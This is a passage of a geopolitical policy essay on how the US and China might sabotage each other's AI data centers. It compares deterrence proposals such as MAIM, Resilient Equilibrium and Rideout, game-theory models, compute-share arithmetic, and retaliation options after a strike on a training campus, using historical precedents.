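On these estimates, the American government would refuse to give in after two out of five successful sabotage campaigns. Refusal would not always mean war, since the United States might only carry on in underground data centers or spread its training across many sites. However, the 17 percent leaves out failed attacks. If China struck and caused a delay of only three months, the second premise would be false, but the United States might still retaliate.

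The numbers are one researcher's judgment, and Delaney does not treat them as fixed. China would be less likely to attack if it thought the United States was likely to retaliate. The numbers would also depend on the type of attack. His list of possible Chinese actions is longer and harsher than the ladder in the original proposal. It runs from cyberattacks through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear weapons, with each step less likely than the one before. He gives a single 60 percent chance of backing down for all of them, although an American president would surely respond differently to a corrupted training run than to a missile.

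Delaney expects the United States to back down mainly because American voters don't much care about dominating the world through AI but do care about avoiding nuclear war. His main doubt is that giving in to sabotage might look weak, so hawks could win the argument even if negotiation served the country better. He suggests that a president might avoid looking weak by blaming the slowdown on American worries about AI safety. That explanation could work after covert sabotage but would be much harder to give if a data center were visibly on fire.

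### Mutual sabotage as a game

RAND has also studied the problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as the two players. In its first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate. But the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

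A small example shows why. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Root. Each cell gives the American score, and China faces the same choices.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4 | 1 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States scores 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States in both cases. China reasons the same way, so both sabotage and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

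Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AI breakthroughs. He finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

The result for repetition is surprising at first, because repeated play often helps players cooperate by making them fear future punishment. Suppose there will be one more round on average. If both states always hold back, each can expect 3 + 3 = 6. A state that sabotages now gets 4, but its rival retaliates in kind from then on, so it can expect only 4 + 1 = 5.

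A wonder weapon can undo this. Suppose the sabotage has an even chance of giving the attacker a permanent lead, so that its rival can no longer punish it and the attacker keeps scoring 4. The attacker's expected score in the later round rises to 2.5, the average of 4 and 1, and its total rises to 6.5, so sabotage now beats cooperation even though the game is repeated.

The ability to preempt an attack increases the reward for striking first. In the single round, a state that expects sabotage gains only 1 point by sabotaging too. If it can strike early enough to disable the rival's attack, it gets 4 points instead of 0, so a state that merely suspects an attack has a much stronger reason to strike.

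The single-round game can't represent retaliation by a victim's surviving armed forces, because both players choose at once and the game then ends. Repeating the game lets a state punish its rival later, which is a form of retaliation, but Root does not list a separate military response among the additions he describes. RAND's other model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to AGI*, is even less relevant to how a victim would respond, because it concerns the choice of whether to accelerate AI development.

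Military retaliation could reverse the result. In the example above, suppose that any state that sabotages has a 40 percent chance of suffering retaliation in which it loses 3 points, an expected loss of 1.2. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does. A state that holds back gets 3 points instead of 2.8 if its rival also holds back, and 0 instead of −0.2 if its rival sabotages.

But the victim also has to be willing to retaliate. Missiles cost money, and firing them invites a reply. In a single round, the victim gains nothing by retaliating after the damage is done, so a rational attacker would not believe the threat. The threat becomes believable if the victim expects further attacks and wants to prevent them, or if public anger would force it to retaliate. Any model that leaves out these factors will probably exaggerate the appeal of sabotage between two states with intact forces.

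In his last version, Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These could give both states a reason to cooperate in preventing the spread of dangerous AI. This partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues, who also expect shared danger to bring rivals to an agreement, though one enforced by the threat of sabotage.

### Avoiding the first blow

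Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and its AI industry much harder to cripple. For data centers, this means hiding, dispersing, and defending them, and keeping spare capacity.

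Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so his strategy also depends on guaranteed retaliation. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because each side could always strike back, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike routine. He wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

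This deals with the victim's decision more directly than MAIM does. A strike after a formal promise would be a clear breach, so the victim would have little doubt that it was aggression. That should make retaliation more likely and the promise more credible. But if a strike came anyway, the victim would find it harder not to retaliate. Mazarr also leaves open which form of retaliation would suit the loss of a data center.

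Mazarr's proposal rests on a different forecast about AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with some fields changing much faster than others, so that no country suddenly gains power over the rest. New weapons and products would still take years to test and build. If so, a rival would have time to catch up and little reason to start a war. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to be such a threshold, and a government that came to share their view might break its promise.

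*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) depends less on a particular forecast. Karl Mueller was also one of the three critics at RAND. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the AI race took, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. A government has less reason to attack a rival's data centers beforehand if it believes it can survive the rival's breakthrough, and less need to retaliate quickly if it can keep its own AI running after an attack.

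Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational alternative, which they call risky. The United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to see how advanced those projects are. This approach shares Mazarr's emphasis on protection and retaliation but drops the reassurance, and it leaves open the possibility that the United States wins the race.

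MAIM and these alternatives conflict most sharply over protection. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and they warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want those projects to be able to survive an attack. A rival could reasonably see a buried data center as insurance against a strike or as preparation for a bid that nobody could stop. The years of construction would be particularly dangerous, because a rival that feared the finished site would have its best chance to attack then. Spare capacity in several ordinary locations might be less alarming, but only if the owner could show that it was keeping the extra chips in reserve and not using them to race.

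## A strike on a training campus in a US-China crisis: the options compared

The August 2026 CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, recommends that Washington prepare for one case of AI sabotage by holding an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

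According to extracts in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes wrote that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. He warned that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in US-China relations. In the passages quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the United States is the "laggard state", attacking a Chinese project that has pulled ahead.

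William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected that such strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also called it "the height of recklessness" to hit data centers because of how someone might use them in the future. This second objection also matters for retaliation, because Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept an American forecast of how the destroyed data center might have been used.

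*Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, suggests how China's government might describe an attack. It calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It adds that China and the United States are nuclear powers and that what a strike would mean "needs no elaboration". A newspaper editorial doesn't commit the government to anything, but this one is hard to reconcile with the hope of MAIM's supporters that a victim would treat a strike as the expected penalty for racing ahead.

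Suppose that in a crisis still short of war, the US or China destroys a large AI training campus on the other's soil.

### How much compute each side could lose

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75 percent of the total performance of the 500 systems it covers was in the United States and 15 percent in China. *Geopolitics of AI*, with a newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI, reports a wider gap, with 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

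The Chinese number is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because China discloses so little, and smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have around 12 percent, close to Epoch AI's customs-based figure. With the low and high smuggling estimates, China would have about 9 or 17 percent.

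Those figures are based on where chips are located. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. They also rent chips, and according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in third countries. Location is the right measure for a bombing, but China could lose access to rented chips without an attack.

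China's individual sites may also be small. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

### The arithmetic of a mirror strike

Let one unit be 1 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States starts with 72 units and China with 10. An attack destroys a campus with 2 units, and the victim retaliates by destroying either 2 of the attacker's units or the same share of the attacker's total as it lost of its own.

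| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| **China loses 2 units** | 72 | 8 | 9 to 1 |
| China replies one for one | 70 | 8 | 8.75 to 1 |
| China replies with an equal share | 57.6 | 8 | 7.2 to 1 |
| **The United States loses 2 units** | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| The United States replies one for one | 70 | 8 | 8.75 to 1 |
| The United States replies with an equal share | 70 | 9.7 | 7.2 to 1 |

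Two units is a very large campus, about 340,000 H100 equivalents, while the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 had 200,000 chips. With a smaller campus, every change in the table would be smaller, but the pattern would be the same.

A one-for-one reply would do little to restore China's relative position. The American strike raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 7.2 to 9, and China's reply lowers it only to 8.75. Because China lost a fifth of its own compute, it would have to destroy a fifth of American compute to return the ratio to 7.2. That is 14.4 units, or 7.2 times what China lost. The multiple always equals the ratio between the two starting totals, so it would be 5 on the older split of 75 to 15, and a little over 4 if China really had 17 percent.

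For the United States the problem is reversed. It could restore the balance by destroying less than a third of a unit, but a one-for-one reply would destroy a fifth of China's compute and leave the United States further ahead than it was before China attacked. Even if American officials called this equal retaliation, Chinese officials could call it a pretext for crippling their industry. Manzo's satellite example has the same problem, but the gap between the two counts is much wider here.

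Most reprisals don't help a state that wants to restore the balance in computing power. If China sank an American ship over a lost campus, it would punish the United States without reducing the advantage in computing power that the United States gained from the strike. A strike on an American campus can do both, so it should appeal most to a government that thinks the AI race is close.

However, an attacker that expects a heavy reply even to a small strike has a reason to start with a large one. Suppose China could destroy at most 10 units of American compute, and the United States expected to lose all 10 whatever it did first. If the United States destroyed 2 Chinese units, it would end with 62 units to China's 8, a ratio of 7.75 to 1, which is hardly worth the losses. If it destroyed 8, it would end with 62 to 2, or 31 to 1. China could weaken that incentive by saving most of its reply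 for a larger attack, but then the United States would keep most of what it gained from a small one.

The United States might also strike the missiles China could use to retaliate. Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so striking them to protect American data centers could look to China like the start of a disarming strike.

This arithmetic does not measure who is ahead in AI. China's best developers have about a seventh of the compute of the American ones and are perhaps months behind, so other factors clearly matter. If the destroyed campus was running the one project that worried the attacker, even destroying an equal share of the attacker's compute would not bring that project back. But CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give either state geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at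 a reasonable cost. A government that believed this would have less reason to strike a campus or to panic after losing one.

### How long the loss would last

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its campus in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Rebuilding a bombed site might take less time than building a new one if its permits and grid connection survived, or more if the attack had wrecked the substation.

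The lost revenue would be large but bearable for a rich country. A 100-megawatt data center with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A one-gigawatt campus would earn about ten times as much, so losing it for 13 to 24 months would cost roughly $26 billion to $48 billion in revenue. This is an upper estimate because rental prices for aging chips tend to fall.

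A country's total compute could recover much sooner than the site. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace, a country that lost a fifth of its chips would be back to its old total in about ten weeks, if it had buildings ready for the new chips. The attacker's compute would also be growing, so the country would still have less compute relative to the attacker than it had before the strike.

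China would struggle to keep that pace, because it can't buy the best chips freely and Huawei can't make enough. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Losing the same 2 units would therefore set the United States back by weeks and China possibly by many months. This gives China the stronger motive to restore the balance, but an equal-share reply would be much harder for it to carry out.

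### The five answers and the four tests

The ratings below are judgments, and they assume a bombing that killed few people.

| Answer | Harm the attacker cares about | Can the attacker tell what it answers? | Can the victim do it? | Place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** absorbs the loss | None | Nothing to misread | Yes, but chips are scarce | Good, if the attacker stops |
| Mirror strike | Small unless it is very large | Yes | Doubtful on American soil | One for one, but it leaves China behind |
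| Controls on materials | Moderate and slow | Yes, if announced | Yes | Good, since licenses can resume |
| Attack on bases or ships | Severe | Yes, if those forces took part | Yes, in the western Pacific | Poor once people die |
| Nuclear threat | Severe if believed | Yes | Only by straining its own pledge | Poor |
| **The United States** absorbs the loss | None | Nothing to misread | Yes, though politically hard | Good, if the attacker stops |
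| Mirror strike | Severe | Yes | Yes | One for one, but China may reject it |
| Sanctions and chip controls | Moderate, since many exist already | Yes, if announced | Yes | Good, since it can lift them |
| Attack on bases or ships | Severe | Yes, if those forces took part | Yes, at a high cost | Poor once people die |
| Nuclear threat | Severe if believed | Yes | Policy allows it | Poor |

### Absorbing the loss

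This would be easier for the United States, which would still have 70 of its 72 units. Five American companies hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so the owner of the ruined campus might be able to rent replacement capacity from a competitor. *AGI Rideout*, Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy, would have prepared it to do that.

Doing nothing would be very hard politically. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted in Fortune (2026), calls data "a strategic asset" that will connect American missiles, aircraft and drones. The same article describes Americans as revolting against new data centers, but few voters who object to one in their own county would be indifferent if China bombed it. A president who did nothing would also have to worry that China would strike another campus.

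China didn't use force after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists. It rejected the American explanation that the bombing was a mistake, allowed large protests and suspended military contacts. The United States later paid compensation. The precedent is weak for a strike on a training campus, because the United States apologized and had no reason to bomb the embassy again, and because China was much poorer and less well armed then.

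China would need some reason to believe the attack was over before it accepted the loss of a campus without retaliating. If the United States had bombed the campus to keep China from reaching AGI, it would presumably bomb the replacement too, so rebuilding would only delay the decision about whether to retaliate.

### Mirror strikes at home and abroad

The United States could hit a Chinese data center with conventional weapons from bombers, ships or submarines, as it hit Iran's enrichment plants. China has air defenses that Iran lacked, but the United States would not need to hit many targets.

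A missile strike would be about the worst way for China to signal limited retaliation, even though it would hit the same kind of target. Most Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads. If American officials saw one heading for Texas, they would have about half an hour to decide what it was, and they could not safely take China's word that it carried conventional explosives and was aimed at a data center.

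A cyber attack avoids this problem but might fail. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, because attackers can't predict the results with confidence and have too few experts to work at scale. He argues that AI agents could change this. If they do, a state that has just lost its best training campus might have fewer agents to retaliate with, depending on where it runs them.

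China could instead attack data centers that American companies own in other countries. As in the Gulf, this would involve a host government, and if the host were an American ally such as Japan, the United States would also have treaty obligations to it. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad too, so the attack would set a precedent for striking foreign data centers, including some that China depends on.

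Each side would have reason to doubt that the other would limit its strikes to data centers. American officials would know that China would still be behind after a one-for-one exchange and might want another round.

### Materials, chips and rented computing

China's strongest response short of force would probably be to restrict exports of raw materials and components. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licenses for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to pause production. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) says American data centers depend on rare earth magnets, transformers, copper cabling and fiber optics. China does not dominate the supply of all of these, but a data center can't open if one essential part is missing.

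Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) defines AI competition broadly. Its map of the industry starts with raw materials and energy, and includes makers of gas turbines, telecom equipment and older types of chips alongside Nvidia and the big cloud companies. A state that loses at the top of this stack may therefore be able to withhold materials or equipment from further down.

Export controls could also serve some of the purpose of a mirror strike. By refusing to license exports of materials for American data centers, China could slow the growth of American compute while it rebuilt its own. The controls would target something similar to what China had lost, so their purpose would be fairly clear. Nobody would die, and China could offer to restore the licenses in return for a promise not to strike again.

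But the measures would be slow. A company with a year's stock of magnets would not run short for a year. Buyers would also look for other suppliers, which would weaken the threat the next time. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, retaliation that took a year to hurt would be of little use. They might also expect the public to find it a feeble response to a bombing.

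The United States has similar tools but has already used many of them. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. It could try harder to stop smuggling, which may account for a third of Chinese compute, and it could press companies in third countries to stop renting American chips to ByteDance and Alibaba. Those steps would reduce China's computing power without military force. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so such a contest would tend to favor Washington.

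Taiwan complicates all of this. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A blockade or war around the island would cut off the chips the United States needs to rebuild. It would also hurt China, but China might care less if it had already lost access to the best chips.

### Bases, ships and the fighting of May 2025

If American aircraft bombed a Chinese campus, the base or carrier they flew from would be an obvious target for retaliation, and China would not have to explain the connection. China has many conventional missiles that can reach American bases in Japan and on Guam, and the United States would be defending those bases with depleted stocks. The war with Iran took "a tremendous toll" on American munitions, including high-end missile interceptors, according to a September 2026 CNAS report.

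The objection to attacking bases and ships is that people live on them. A carrier has a crew of about 5,000. China would be responding to the loss of a nearly empty building with an attack that could kill hundreds, crossing what Gurantz considers the most important threshold. China could give warning, as Iran did before it fired at Al Udeid, but Chinese commanders who feared losing their launchers to an American attack might advise against it.

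An American attack on Chinese forces would have the same drawback. If the missiles had come from the Chinese mainland, attacking the launch site would have the added drawback of striking Chinese soil. Hitting a ship at sea would avoid that but would probably kill more people than hitting an empty launch site.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought this sort of exchange in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir on April 22, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it called terrorist camps, and said it had spared military facilities. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft. Drone attacks followed, and by May 10 each side was firing at the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, after American mediation and a call between their senior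 military operations officers.

The limit India offered on the first night, "no military targets", lasted about three days. Neither government was willing to leave an attack on its own territory unanswered. But both used only conventional weapons, neither sent its army across the border, and the fighting ended within four days, when each could claim a success. On the last day, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defense minister then said no meeting was planned, but the military's announcement probably helped prompt calls from foreign governments.

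The India-Pakistan case suggests that nuclear restraint can hold but that reprisals are hard to keep small and contained. It differs from a Pacific crisis because India and Pakistan had fought before, had a working hotline and could each get what they wanted by publicly claiming success. A government trying to undo a rival's lead in AI would need a physical result, and it might keep fighting until it got one.

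### Nuclear threats and the precedent of 1969

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated the pledge in a white paper in November 2025. A conventional attack on a data center would not release it from that promise, so China would give up a position it has held for six decades if it openly threatened to use nuclear weapons in response. Other countries might never trust the pledge again, though some American officials already distrust it.

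American policy leaves more room for a nuclear response. The Biden administration's 2022 review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies. The 2018 policy that Wildeford and Delaney cite had listed significant non-nuclear attacks on civilian "infrastructure" among such circumstances, and a training campus might count as infrastructure. But a president's threat of nuclear war over 3 percent of the country's compute would be hard to believe, and a threat over a suspected decisive Chinese lead would be only somewhat more believable.

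Either state can make a threat without stating it openly, by putting forces on alert, sending submarines to sea, or having a newspaper remark that the meaning of an attack needs no elaboration. These signals commit the state to less than an ultimatum would and are easier to drop, but they are also easier to misread, particularly for a government that already suspects a disarming strike is coming.

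One argument for restraint is that losing the campus would not decide the nuclear balance. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. States can keep their command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile by less conventional means would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. If the victim's leaders accepted this, they could lose the AI race and still expect to deter an invasion. Delaney uses the argument to explain why superintelligence might not bring decisive dominance, and leaders in a crisis might not find it reassuring enough to hold back.

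The 1969 border conflict between the Soviet Union and China is a partial precedent for these options. On March 2 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. Two weeks later Soviet forces retaliated in kind on the same island but on a larger scale, with tanks and rocket artillery. This did not settle the dispute. In August Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese border unit in Xinjiang, far to the west. Soviet officials also began asking foreign diplomats, including Americans, how their governments would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities.

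China's nuclear program was then its most prized technology, and was still small enough for the Soviet Union to consider destroying. The threat helped bring about a meeting between the two prime ministers at Beijing's airport in September and border talks in October. But China's leaders were so afraid of a surprise attack that they left Beijing that month and put the armed forces on alert. The threat also gave them a new reason to seek better relations with the United States, which Moscow very much wanted to prevent.

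So a nuclear threat did get the weaker side to negotiate, after six months and a serious war scare. It probably helped that the Soviet Union had by far the larger arsenal. China now has hundreds of warheads, and an American threat would invite a Chinese one. The Soviets never carried out the attack on China's nuclear sites, so we can't tell from 1969 what China would have done after losing them.

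### Likelier answers after malware and after bombs

What follows is a judgment, and no past case is close enough to give it much support.

| Answer | After covert cyber sabotage | After bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing the loss | Likeliest first response for both | Unlikely for the United States, possible for China |
| Mirror strike | Quite likely, by cyber attack and months later | Likely for the United States, less so for China |
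| Economic measures | Possible, once the victim is sure who did it | Very likely, together with something else |
| Attack on bases or ships | Very unlikely | Likely for China, quite likely for the United States |
| Nuclear threat | Very unlikely | Vague signals likely, an open threat unlikely |

Stokes expects that cyber sabotage might not bring large-scale retaliation, which fits the record of cyber attacks and the surveys by Kreps and Schneider. This expectation is less likely to hold if the sabotage goes on for months or wrecks the power equipment, because the victim can then no longer pretend that nothing happened.

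After a bombing, the two countries would probably respond differently. The United States can reach Chinese data centers with conventional weapons, and a one-for-one reply would look moderate to Americans while doing China great harm. A president who wanted to seem both firm and restrained might well choose it. China can't easily do the same on American soil. Its best conventional weapons are aimed at bases and ships in the western Pacific, so a Chinese government that felt it had to use force would be drawn toward the targets with the most people on them. It might try export controls and a cyber attack first. China's choice would depend largely on whether the bombs had killed Chinese engineers and whether its leaders expected a second strike.

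An American planner who asks only whether China would bomb Texas could therefore miss the more probable reply. The exercise Stokes recommends would be more useful if it gave the Chinese team a ruined campus, an intact missile force and several turns to respond. It could also test whether messages would get through. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Either side could use such a channel to say what it had hit, what it would leave alone and what would make it stop.
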